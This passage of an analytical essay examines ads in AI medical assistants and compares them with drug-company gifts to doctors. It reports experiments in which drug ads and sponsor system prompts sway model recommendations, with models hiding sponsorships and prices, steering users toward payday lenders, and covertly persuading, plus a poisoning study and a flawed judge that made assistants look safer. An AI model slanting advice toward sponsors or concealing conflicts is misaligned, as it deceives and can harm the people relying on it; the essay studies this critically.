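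The ads appear during the few seconds the software takes to gather evidence and write its answer. Daniel Nadler, the chief executive, told MedCity News that doctors would have to wait anyway, that the ad and the answer are always separate, and that the ad disappears once the answer is ready. OpenEvidence (2024) describes its answer and ad systems as "fully unconnected" and says advertisers will never be able to influence the answers.

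If that is accurate, these are labelled ads outside the model's context, like the ones in ChatGPT. But "fully unconnected" is hard to take literally, because MedCity News reports that the company collects data on the topics clinicians engage with and can use it to tailor ads to their specialty and interests. Some information must therefore pass from the questions to the ads, even if none passes from the ads to the answers.

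OpenEvidence's advertising policy, last updated in August 2024, is also broader than Nadler's description. It allows contextual ads, which advertisers match to what the user is reading, and native ads, which imitate the surrounding content. It also allows ads to link to sponsored content on OpenEvidence's platform. The company may not use all of these formats. It can change the policy at any time by posting a new one.

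Showing the ad first could also affect what a doctor prescribes, even if it has no influence on the answer. A doctor who has just asked how to treat a patient sees a drug's name, waits, and then reads an answer that may list that drug among several equivalent options. Whether and how often this changes the doctor's choice is an open question, because OpenEvidence's statements about separating ads from answers don't address what doctors go on to prescribe.

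In May 2026 Doximity, a professional network for doctors, also began selling drug companies access to doctors who use its AI search tool, Ask. The tool was previously called DoxGPT, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Doximity inks partnerships with Aledade, Photon as it ramps up AI spending*. Doximity's chief executive told investors that the new product for drug companies would reach prescribers "in the exact moments they're researching options", according to a transcript published by Webull. The company had signed its first few deals with large drug companies but expected little revenue from them this financial year.

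Doximity also sells a set of AI tools to hospitals. Barchart's *Doximity Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that 140 health systems had bought it, giving more than 250,000 prescribers access. It is unclear whether doctors at those hospitals will see the ads.

OpenEvidence is moving into hospital record systems, where Practice Fusion's alerts appeared. In December it began offering hospitals free deployment across their whole organisation (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). If the hospital version carries ads, drug companies could reach doctors while they have a patient's record open.

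### Subscription-funded rivals

Older reference tools mostly charge for access. UpToDate, one of the best known, sells no advertising, according to EMARKETER's *Openevidence Trends & Statistics*, and DynaMed sells to health systems. A subscription publisher also has a secondary interest, because it needs hospitals to renew, but it does not earn more when doctors notice a particular drug.

EBSCO, the company behind DynaMed, urges doctors not to use tools that carry drug ads. It recalls the marketing of OxyContin and objects to showing ads while a doctor waits for an answer. It also cites the medical journal editors' rule against selling ads to run beside articles on the same product.

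EBSCO would gain customers if doctors took this advice, which is a reason to check its claims but not to dismiss them. Its main factual claim, that drug ads appear while doctors wait, matches Nadler's own account. Its suggestion that such ads manipulate doctors is less well supported, because EBSCO offers no measurement of their effect. The evidence on sales visits makes some effect plausible, but those visits often include lunch and last longer than an ad on a loading screen.

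### Singh and Mello's case for stricter rules

In June 2026 the physician Nina Singh and the legal scholar Michelle Mello argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that these tools need firm advertising policies. They contend that targeted ads can influence clinicians, especially when clinicians see many of them and when the ads appear next to relevant clinical questions. As summarised in Populer's *AI-Powered CDS in Medicine*, they call for a clear separation between ads and answers, transparent labels, strict limits on targeting ads to specific questions, and continuing oversight by health systems and professional organisations. (The JAMA Network supplies content to OpenEvidence, so the journal published this despite a business tie to the best-known company it concerns.)

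OpenEvidence already says it separates and labels its ads, so the main disagreement is likely to be about targeting and oversight. Oversight by health systems will be difficult because OpenEvidence grew by signing up doctors directly rather than through their hospitals. The new hospital deployments might help, since a hospital could refuse to install the software unless it has no drug ads.

The usual reply is that ads keep the tools free. OpenEvidence says advertising lets it serve small practices on the same terms as large, wealthy institutions. Singh and Mello partly agree. They think subscriptions would reduce some of the risks, but that advertising gives access to clinicians whose institutions do not subscribe. This access is a benefit because a doctor in a small practice with no good reference tool may give worse advice than one who has a good tool with ads.

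However, the reply supports raising money, not any particular way of placing ads. Practice Fusion's software was also free and served the same kind of independent doctor, so if free access justified every placement that brought in revenue, it would have justified the pain alert.

Free access most easily justifies ads unrelated to the question, such as ads for a conference or ads chosen only by the doctor's specialty. Ads matched to the question are much harder to justify this way because they reach doctors just as they are choosing a treatment. They would be necessary only if less targeted ads could not cover the cost of the service. Sacra's estimate of $150 million in annual revenue for OpenEvidence works out to about $200 for each of 757,000 clinicians. The company's gross margin is reportedly 90%, so the direct cost of serving each clinician would be about $20 a year. Salaries and research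 are extra, and only the company knows how much less it would earn from untargeted ads. But these rough figures suggest that it could give up a good deal of revenue and still answer questions for free.

The reply also applies only to clinicians who could not otherwise get access. Many of OpenEvidence's users work for hospitals that already buy software, and Doximity has shown that hospitals will pay for AI tools. A company could charge those hospitals for an ad-free version and show ads only to other users. Fewer doctors would then see drug ads, though those in the poorest practices would see the most.

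The tool is also not free to everyone. A drug company will keep paying $200 a year to reach a clinician only if it expects to earn at least that much from additional prescriptions, which patients and insurers pay for.

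## Why payment changes judgement, and which causes apply to an assistant

Practice Fusion's sales staff knew what their client was paying for, but most doctors who accept a sandwich from a sales representative have agreed to nothing in return. Even so, their prescribing shifts a little towards the company's drug. Researchers offer several explanations: doctors want to return favours, they weigh evidence in their own interest without noticing, they find excuses for accepting gifts, and they keep hearing one side of the story. The second premise of the argument is that such causes have counterparts in AI assistants. Only some do, and often a cause applies differently to the model than to the company that runs it.

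### Returning a favour

The usual explanation for why small gifts influence people is reciprocity, the feeling that one ought to give something back. Katz, Caplan and Merz (2003), in *All Gifts Large and Small*, argue that this feeling does not depend on the size of the gift, or on whether the recipient likes the giver. They describe a pharmacy where customers spent 17% more after the owner gave them a fifty-cent key ring as they came in. A veterans' charity got replies from about 18% of the people it wrote to, and from 35% when it included free address labels.

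The giver of a gift can also choose how the recipient returns the favour. A doctor has little that a drug company wants except prescriptions. People are more receptive to what they hear while enjoying a meal, which gives lunch an advantage over other gifts.

None of these examples involved prescribing, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet tested how trivial gifts affect it. (Pfizer partly sponsored their work through an unrestricted gift to their university's bioethics centre.) Later research filled part of the gap. The effect that Carey and colleagues found did not depend on large payments, which is what reciprocity would predict. But the sales pitch could explain that result equally well, because a representative can say the same things over a cheap lunch as over an expensive one.

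### Bias that feels like good judgement

A doctor can also become biased without owing anyone a favour. The psychologist Jason Dana reviewed the evidence in an appendix to the Institute of Medicine's 2009 report, and found that people who stand to gain from a conclusion tend to give too much weight to the evidence for it, without intending to or realising it. Much of this research is about judgements of fairness, so it may not apply to medicine. If it does, a doctor who owns shares in a company that makes a statin could carefully read the trials of that statin and a competing one, try hard to be objective, and still think the company's statin looked better.

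Doctors seem to recognise this weakness mainly in other doctors. *Of principles and pens* (Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee, 2001) surveyed 105 doctors in the first two years of specialist training at one university hospital programme. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, 39% said industry promotion influenced their own prescribing, while 84% said it influenced other doctors. In a survey of 217 American obstetricians and gynaecologists, summarised in *Drawing an ethical line* (2006), about a third said free samples influenced prescribing, and respondents thought other doctors were more easily swayed than themselves.

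The gap between these beliefs is what one would expect if people cannot see this bias in themselves, though both beliefs could be true, since a few suggestible colleagues would justify the second. This explanation also fits other research cited by Katz and colleagues, which found that doctors who received more gifts were more likely to believe that gifts had no effect. These surveys recorded opinions and not prescriptions, so they do not measure influence, but they help to explain why doctors do not guard against it.

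### Finding an excuse

Many of the doctors in the Steinman survey who thought certain gifts inappropriate had accepted them anyway, or said they would. *Because I'm Worth It* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2010), a randomised trial, examined how doctors in training overcome such objections. In the comparison group, 21.7% found industry gifts acceptable, according to Medical Xpress' *Research: How doctors rationalize acceptance of industry gifts* (2010). The share was 47.5% among doctors first reminded of the sacrifices they made for their training, and 60.3% among those who read a suggested justification for taking gifts.

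Most doctors in the last group rejected the justification when the researchers asked about it, as CHIBE's *Behavioral Economics in Action* also reports, but it seems to have influenced them anyway. However, the trial measured attitudes to gifts and did not cover drugs. Rationalisation explains how a doctor comes to have a conflict of interest, and the other causes have to explain how the conflict affects prescribing.

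### Hearing one side

The last cause is selective information, which can change a doctor's judgement without gifts, greed or self-justification. Suppose two drugs have each done well in five trials and badly in five. A representative who describes only the first drug's five successes has said nothing false, and a doctor who hears nothing else would be reasonable to prefer that drug. Repeated visits make this worse if they crowd out other sources. A busy doctor may see the representative every month but read an independent review only once a year.

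A doctor who knows that a representative's information is one-sided can allow for this, but only roughly, because it is much harder to guess what the representative has left out than to suspect that something is missing.

### Counterparts in the model and the company

| Cause in doctors | In the model | In the company and its staff |
|---|---|---|
| Returning a favour | No counterpart, since a model receives no gifts | Possible for staff who deal with advertisers |
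| Unconscious bias towards one's own interest | A partial counterpart, if training rewards revenue | Likely, since salaries and shares depend on revenue |
| Finding an excuse | No counterpart, since a model does not decide whether to take the money | Likely |
| Hearing one side | A close counterpart, through the context and the training text | Possible, if advertisers are the outsiders that staff hear from most |

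One-sided information is the cause that applies best to an assistant, because a model works from whatever text it receives. If the only passage about a treatment in its context comes from the manufacturer, the answer will probably draw on that passage. The model may also have learned about the drug from independent sources during training, just as a doctor may remember a lecture that contradicts the sales pitch. The next section describes experiments on which source influences the answer more.

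A doctor may need several visits from a sales representative before changing a habit, while a single advertisement in an assistant's context can affect the next sentence it writes. The advertisement's influence normally ends with the conversation, unless a memory feature carries the text forward. Text in the training data has a much longer-lasting influence. Wójcik and colleagues cite an experiment in which tampering with as little as 0.001% of a model's medical training text led to more harmful answers, while standard tests showed no difference. The experiment involved sabotage, not marketing, but it suggests that a company could have some effect without filling the internet with its material.

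Training that rewards revenue would produce results like those of self-serving bias, even though the model has no desire for money. As an invented example, suppose an operator scores answers out of 100 for medical quality and adds one point whenever the user clicks a link to buy. Two equivalent treatments each score 80 for quality, but 30% of users click on the first and 10% on the second, so the average scores are 80.3 and 80.1. Training towards higher scores would slightly favour the first treatment, even though revenue contributes very little to the total. A treatment that was several points better for quality would still score higher overall. The bias would show up mainly where the options are equally good, so a test of medical accuracy would miss it.

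Operator instructions are more like an employer's orders than gifts. A doctor ordered to favour one company's painkiller would know that something was wrong and could refuse or tell someone. Models can refuse too. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which one leading model, GPT-5.2, almost always declined to argue for conspiracy theories. But an instruction to name a partner's allergy tablet first looks like normal retail practice, and a model has much less reason to refuse it.

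The human causes apply more directly to the people who build the product. They choose its sources, write its system prompt, set its advertising rules and decide which harms to test for, and many of them gain if revenue grows. A manager reviewing a new ad format could sincerely find the evidence of harm unconvincing, just as the doctor with shares could sincerely prefer one statin. Staff can also justify advertising on the grounds that it pays for free access, which is partly true and probably more persuasive for that reason. The research studied other people, so applying it to company staff is an extrapolation, though a smaller one than applying it to the model.

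The second premise is therefore about half right. Reciprocity, the best-known explanation for why free lunches influence doctors, does not apply to a model, but one-sided information can reach a model as easily as it reaches a doctor.

### Scale, tailoring and testing

Drug companies have to influence doctors one at a time, and different companies reach different doctors, which gives patients some protection. If payments had led one doctor in five to favour a certain drug, and the doctors were independent, a patient who saw two doctors would have a 1 in 25 chance that both favoured it. Real doctors are less independent because they influence their colleagues, as Agha and Zeltzer found with blood thinners. But a patient who asks the same assistant twice gets no independent second opinion, and one change to its system prompt can slant millions of answers to different patients in the same direction.

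An assistant can also fit its advice to the person more closely than most sales material can. A representative may know what a doctor prescribes, but a user may have just told the assistant what they fear, what they can afford and which treatments have failed. In *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*, Erickson (2025) calls this the "fake friend dilemma", in which users believe that an assistant is acting for them when it serves somebody else's goals. Erickson prompted ChatGPT to produce example conversations in which a depressed user receives suggestions for Pepsi, the antidepressant Lexapro and, at worst, vodka, but did not claim that these answers occurred naturally. The Lexapro example is the most instructive because the drug might help, so the user would have no reason to suspect an advertisement.

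Other differences favour the assistant. An operator can leave an ad out of the model's context and be confident that the ad has no direct effect on the answer, whereas a doctor can't unhear a sales pitch. An operator that discovers a slant in its instructions to the model can also remove it for everyone the same afternoon, but nobody could change the habits of several hundred thousand prescribers that quickly.

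Assistants are also much easier to experiment on than doctors. To study how promotion affects doctors, researchers have had to send in actors, as Kravitz and colleagues did, or wait for hospitals to change their rules. With an assistant, they can repeat a paired test as often as they like, changing only the ad. But outsiders can do this properly only if they can reproduce the product's real settings, which the operator controls and may change between runs.

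### From slanted advice to a decision

A doctor who favours a drug can prescribe it, but an assistant can only advise, so a slanted answer does harm only if the user follows it. For prescription drugs, the answer has to change what the patient asks for, and then a doctor has to agree, as doctors in the Kravitz trial often did. For supplements and other products that people buy for themselves, the user's decision is enough.

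An experiment on book shopping comes closest to testing this step. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest. When people used an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. When they used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did.

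The share rose to 61.2% when the chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books. When the instructions also required it to hide what it was doing, the share was 40.7%, still far higher than with ordinary placement. All five models gave similar results. People who had received the sales talk were about as willing as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar for it, which suggests that they had not merely given in.

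Choosing between equivalent drugs resembles this task in one important way, since most patients have no settled opinion about which statin they want. But the stakes are higher with a medicine than with a novel, so people may check the advice more carefully or ask a pharmacist. The weak effect of placement is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that listing a sponsor's product first may do little unless the assistant also argues for it.

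Advice can also change what people do without changing what they believe. In July 2026, Gorodnichenko and Heil ran a randomised trial with about 4,000 Americans, reported in *What Would Jeeves Do?*. Some participants talked to an AI assistant about inflation and their finances for up to five minutes, and it generally advised them to cut back. The conversation changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but barely changed their understanding of economics. Similarly, patients often know that their blood pressure is high but not what to do about it. A test that measured only their beliefs could miss the effect of a slanted answer.

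### What the political experiments add

Most research on AI persuasion concerns politics. The largest comparison with skilled humans, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved people's views on British policy 4.6 points further, on a 100-point scale, than elite competitive debaters who had researched the topics in advance. It also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. Compared with people who had a conversation on an unrelated subject, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

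The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a human's writing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, supports this explanation. In that study, the AI lost much of its effect when it had to argue without evidence, but not when it kept its messages short or announced that it was trying to persuade.

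Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones and that people mostly could not tell which speakers had made things up. Costello and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to tell a model to use only accurate information. This greatly reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories. It would help less with drugs, because someone promoting one of several equivalent treatments can describe that drug's real advantages and leave out those of its rivals without lying.

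Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report a quite different result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In a field experiment, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

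Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes the stronger claim that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world. This is a fair objection to treating laboratory figures as forecasts, but it is less convincing about commercial influence, which could be large and still go unnoticed. A shift from one antihistamine to another would appear mainly in sales figures, and few people outside the companies would be looking for it.

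### Why the political results do not carry over to drugs

The 1-point result probably underestimates the effect on drug choice. Few people ask a chatbot about economic policy in a normal week, so a chatbot may get few chances to covertly influence their views on it, whereas someone who asks which sleeping tablet to buy has raised the subject themselves. People also tend to have political opinions already and to hear them defended elsewhere, but hardly anyone has a longstanding commitment to a brand of sleeping tablet.

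The 21-point result, and those of Hackenburg and colleagues, are probably too high. Hackenburg's participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes in conversation with a persuader, while a person with a rash may read one answer and leave. Models also have little effect unless they are arguing for something. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for one side changed people's views, but the same models had no detectable effect when they simply provided information. Finally, a change in someone's opinion may not change what they buy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on both attitudes and behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that the two can be unrelated.

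The effects also fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is a serious weakness for a political campaign but matters less to a drug company, because a patient only has to favour the drug until the appointment, and a prescription for a chronic condition may then be renewed for years.

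There is little evidence from health itself. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Four of the 12 comparisons were about health, but they all used single written messages from older models, so participants couldn't ask questions or object. The *Levers* study found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message.

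People may also fail to absorb an assistant's advice, good or bad. Wójcik and colleagues cite a study by Bean and colleagues in which help from language models did not improve how well ordinary people dealt with medical problems. Whatever limited the effect of good advice there might also limit the effect of a sponsor's advice, although remembering one product's name is easier than following a diagnosis. A direct test would give people with a real health complaint either a neutral or a slanted assistant, then record what they bought and what they asked their doctor to prescribe.

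## Experiments with drug advertisements and sponsor instructions

No trial of that kind seems to exist, but researchers have tested whether commercial material changes what a model recommends. The third premise depends on this earlier step. Their experiments cover two of the channels described earlier: advertisements given to the model along with the question, and operator instructions that encourage it to favour a sponsor.

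### A drug ad before the question

The main test with medicines is *Ad-verse Effects*, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026. They gave 33 clinical cases written by physicians to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and in the main experiment the model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient. The case appeared either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug ad. The ad described the product but contained no request to recommend it, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026), an article on a French site about AI in medicine. The patient's details and the options stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the model's choices must come from the ad.

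The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it, an increase of about 13 responses in every 100. On balance, the ad changed about one in five of the 65 responses that would otherwise have gone to other drugs.

Shryock reports that the researchers analysed 258,559 responses, so chance variation between individual answers hardly matters. But the responses covered only 33 patient cases, and asking about the same patient thousands of times doesn't show what would happen with other patients.

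The shift varied widely between developers. It was more than 20 points for the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's three most advanced models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) showed no clear effect. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide for someone who uses only one assistant. A model can also receive an ad and give much the same answers as before, so one-sided text in the context does not always influence a model the way a one-sided sales visit might influence a doctor. It is unclear why some models are more resistant.

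In a few instances the ad reversed the choice completely, from never picking the drug to always picking it. Shryock describes these as four cases, but the French article describes four combinations of model and case, two of which involved dapagliflozin for heart failure in two different models. The second description is more likely to be right, because a case could hardly flip for all 12 models if three of them showed no clear effect. The 12 models and 33 cases make 396 combinations, so complete reversals were rare.

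The researchers also let the models explain some of their choices in free text. Only 29.9% of these answers mentioned the ad, with rates from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4% for other answers. Some of that gap would exist even without the ad, since anyone who recommends a drug will probably mention the same strengths as its maker. The models' stated confidence did not change, so users could not tell from it that an ad had influenced the choice.

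The most reassuring result in the study is that the ads did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. In the trial by Kravitz and colleagues, by contrast, doctors who heard a brand name prescribed antidepressants about as often for a weak reason as for a good one. The models seem to have still distinguished medically sound options from unsound ones, at least when the ad was the only pressure on them and the better options were on the list.

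### An odds ratio of 1.69

The odds of choosing the advertised drug were 0.538 (35 to 65) without the ad and 0.908 (47.6 to 52.4) with it, an odds ratio of about 1.69. The studies of doctors' meals also report odds ratios, and DeJong and colleagues found almost exactly the same one for nebivolol after one meal. The match is a coincidence and does not mean that an ad affects a model as much as a meal affects a doctor.

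One reason is that the two numbers measure different things. DeJong and colleagues compared doctors who had accepted a meal with other doctors, some of whom may have liked the drug less to begin with. Omar and colleagues asked the same model the same question twice, so their number estimates the ad's effect. A doctor's prescriptions over many months are also very different from a single choice from a list of four made just after reading an ad.

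The drugs also started at very different rates, and the same odds ratio adds many more percentage points to a 35% rate than to a 4% rate.

The odds ratio of 1.69 is also hard to interpret because it comes from averages over very different cases and models. Suppose that half the cases start at 10% and half at 60%, and that an ad multiplies the odds by 2.25 in every case. The two shares would rise to 20% and about 77%, and their average would rise from 35% to 48.6%. An odds ratio calculated from those averages would be 1.75, not 2.25. The figure therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the influence of the ads. The change in percentage points, reported separately for each model, is easier to interpret.

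### Whether a shift between equivalent options harms anyone

The shift often happened among drugs that were all suitable for the patient. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Arzneimittelwerbung beeinflusst Therapieempfehlungen von KI-Chatbots* (2026) likewise reports that the ads changed recommendations without breaching clinical guidelines. A critic could object that if every option is acceptable, the patient loses nothing when an ad decides between them, and the advertiser's money helps pay for a free service.

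The objection is stronger than it may seem, because something has to break the tie. Doctors often break it by habit and models may break it by favouring familiar names, so there is no particular reason to treat the 35% without the ad as the right number. The book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues also gives the objection some support, because people who had heard a sales talk did not value their book significantly less. However, *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that knowing which product a model selects does not show how much that product helps the person who gets it.

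The objection is weakest on cost, which Omar and colleagues did not study. Equally suitable drugs can have very different prices. Makers of cheap generics have little reason to advertise, because a patient who asks for the ingredient may get a rival's version, so ads will tend to favour more expensive products. Suppose 100,000 people ask an assistant about a condition that a $10-a-month generic and a $60-a-month brand treat equally well. A shift of 12.6 percentage points would change the recommendation for 12,600 of them. If one in ten of those people took the brand instead of the generic, the extra cost would be $756,000 a year. These prices are invented, but *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a simulation suggesting that models' bias towards certain brands could raise drug spending substantially even without ads.

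Side effects are another problem. A guideline may treat two antidepressants as equally good first choices, although one is more likely to cause weight gain and the other to disturb sleep. The better choice depends on which side effect the person minds more. This is harder to judge when an answer repeats an ad's claims about one drug and gives little detail about the other. Physicians wrote the cases in the experiment, so the cases presumably included the details a doctor would want. Real users leave things out, and an option that looks acceptable from their description may not be.

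Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Shryock that an answer can be clinically reasonable and still raise a question about "why the AI arrived at that answer". Someone who asks which drug suits them expects the answer to depend on their own situation. When two drugs are equally suitable, choosing at random would be no more personal than following an ad, but over many patients it would favour neither company, whereas an ad pushes every such choice towards the company that paid. A company that can win these choices by advertising also has less reason to offer a lower price or better evidence.

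The study gives little reason to think labelled ads make a model's choice of drug medically unsafe, so the objection is correct on that point. But an operator could fund the same free service by showing ads beside the answer.

### Sponsors on a flight-booking site

Operators can tell a model to favour a product instead of relying on an ad that describes it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models respond to such instructions. In most of their tests, the model served as the assistant for a flight-booking site that earned commissions from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged it to prioritise those airlines' flights but left the decision to the model. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random each time, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results.

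They describe seven situations in which the user's interest and the company's can conflict. The last column of the table below gives invented medical parallels, which the study did not test.

| Conflict | What the models did | A medical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar products, and the sponsor's costs more | 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsor's flight more than half of the time | A branded tablet and a cheaper generic |
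| The user has already chosen a rival | Every model sometimes brought up the sponsor's flight | A patient asks where to buy a particular generic |
| The user will choose between two products | Grok 4.1 Fast nearly always described the sponsor's flight more warmly when it mentioned it, and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did | A comparison of two statins |
| The user might be wary of a sponsored product | Many answers did not mention the sponsorship | A clinic that pays for referrals |
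| The sponsor's product has a drawback, in this case its price | On average, 21% of answers that brought up the sponsor's flight concealed prices | A side effect missing from a comparison |
| The model can do the job itself | Every model tried to solve a maths problem, and many also advertised a study service | Advice about a cold that ends by selling a consultation |
| The sponsor's product is likely to hurt the user | All the models shown except Claude Opus 4.5 recommended payday lenders at least 60% of the time | A supplement that interacts badly with the user's medicine |

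In the basic test, the user wanted a recommendation, and the sponsor's flight cost nearly twice as much as a comparable one. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsor's flight 83% of the time, Qwen 3 Next 70%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. Rewording the instruction in two ways made no significant difference.

Larger models were more protective of users than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families and, to a lesser extent, among the GPT models, but less protective in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. A developer therefore can't assume that this problem will go away as its models become more capable.

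Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops when models brought up a sponsor. The models favoured the sponsor through which flight they mentioned, how warmly they described it and what they left out. Good sales representatives use much the same methods, which a fact-checker would not catch.

### Richer and poorer users

On average, the models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well-off (64.1%) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%). The researchers hinted at wealth through details such as the user's occupation. The gap was 62 points for DeepSeek-R1 and only 2 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro also had a large gap, but its size is unclear because the paper gives the rate for poorer users as 27% in one place and 0% in another.

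When models reasoned step by step before answering, they recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users 17.5 percentage points more often. They recommended it to poorer users 9 points less often, though that drop could be due to chance.

The flights were comparable, so a rich person got nothing for the extra money, even if they would hardly miss it. Similarly, if a user mentions good insurance, a health assistant might treat the price of a brand-name drug as unimportant, and the insurer would then pay for it.

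Wu and colleagues went further and estimated how much each model seemed to care about the user's money and the company's. They modelled the probability of recommending the sponsored flight as

P = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁)

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the other one, w the user's wealth and r the site's commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is its sensitivity to how much the extra cost matters to the user, and γ is its sensitivity to what the company earns.

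If a sponsored flight costs $1,350 and an alternative costs $600, the extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000 but less than 0.4% for someone with $200,000. A 1% commission on the sponsored flight would earn the site $13.50, and a 20% commission would earn it $270. A model's recommendations would depend strongly on the user's wealth if it put the user first, and on the commission if it put the company first.

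Most models responded to wealth, but their response to the commission was inconsistent. Some already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate. The Institute of Medicine's committee judged a doctor's conflict of interest more severe when more money was at stake, but a model told to favour a sponsor may do so as readily for a trivial fee as for a large one. A cap on what sponsors pay would therefore probably do little to protect users.

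Even when the user could afford only the cheaper flight, models recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. When the user could afford neither, the average was 31.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the more expensive flight to 93.3% of apparently poor users.

Telling a model to act only for the customer helped in many cases but not all. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended the sponsor more often after being told whose interests to serve, even when told to consider only the customer. Their rates of recommending the sponsor were often above 90%. An operator that tells a model to put patients first would still have to test whether the instruction works.

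### Payday lenders

In the most disturbing test, which involved a harmful product, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Payday lenders make short-term, high-cost loans that can trap people in debt, so a careful model could have followed the instruction by never mentioning them.

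Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the lenders in at most 1% of trials. GPT-5.1 did so in 71%, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next reached 100% with little or no reasoning. Models that did well on one kind of conflict did not always do well on another. GPT-5.1, for example, never advertised a study service after solving the maths problem, despite often recommending the lenders.

This seems to conflict with the finding that drug ads did not clearly make models recommend inferior medicines. Possible explanations are that an operator's instruction carries more authority than an ad, that developers may have trained their models to be more careful about drugs than about loans, and that the two experiments used different models. An obvious next test would be to instruct a health assistant to promote an inferior drug. In a study of health disinformation cited by Wójcik and colleagues, hidden instructions often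 produced false health claims, which gives some reason to expect that a model's caution about medicine would not stop it from complying.

### A replication and its three faults

Maier and colleagues, in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these experiments in May 2026 on 12 models. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which Wu and colleagues had also tested. The open-weight models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models recommended it 53% of the time on average.

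The replication almost went wrong. When Maier and colleagues rebuilt the experiment from its written description, three faults distorted the results without causing any visible error:

- They used another language model to judge the answers and allowed it only 64 tokens (fragments of text) for each verdict. It spent them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7% instead of about 65%.
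- Some models delivered their answers in a part of the output meant for reasoning. The software saved these as empty replies, and the judge never assessed them.
- The judge could read the models' private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. It concluded that the models had told users about the sponsorship. The apparent rate of concealment was 3%, when the original study had found about 96%.

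A company could make any of these mistakes while checking its own assistant, and the first and third would make the product look much safer than it was. Even after these mistakes were fixed, three judges who read the same 1,000 replies put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. Precise percentages from this kind of study are therefore open to some doubt, although the general finding held with all three judges.

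One claimed match with the original also looks doubtful. Maier and colleagues estimated α for GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.81 and called this close to the original 0.86. But the original values may be probabilities, since they all lie between 0 and 1 and the value for Claude Opus 4.5 is 0. In the formula, an α of 0 would mean recommending the sponsor half of the time when nothing else mattered. If the original figures are probabilities, the 86% should be compared with the 69% that an α of 0.81 implies, which is not very close.

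The evidence is stronger that users' wealth affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations more than the size of the commission did. At a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of users with $500 and 93% of users with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points at any level of wealth.

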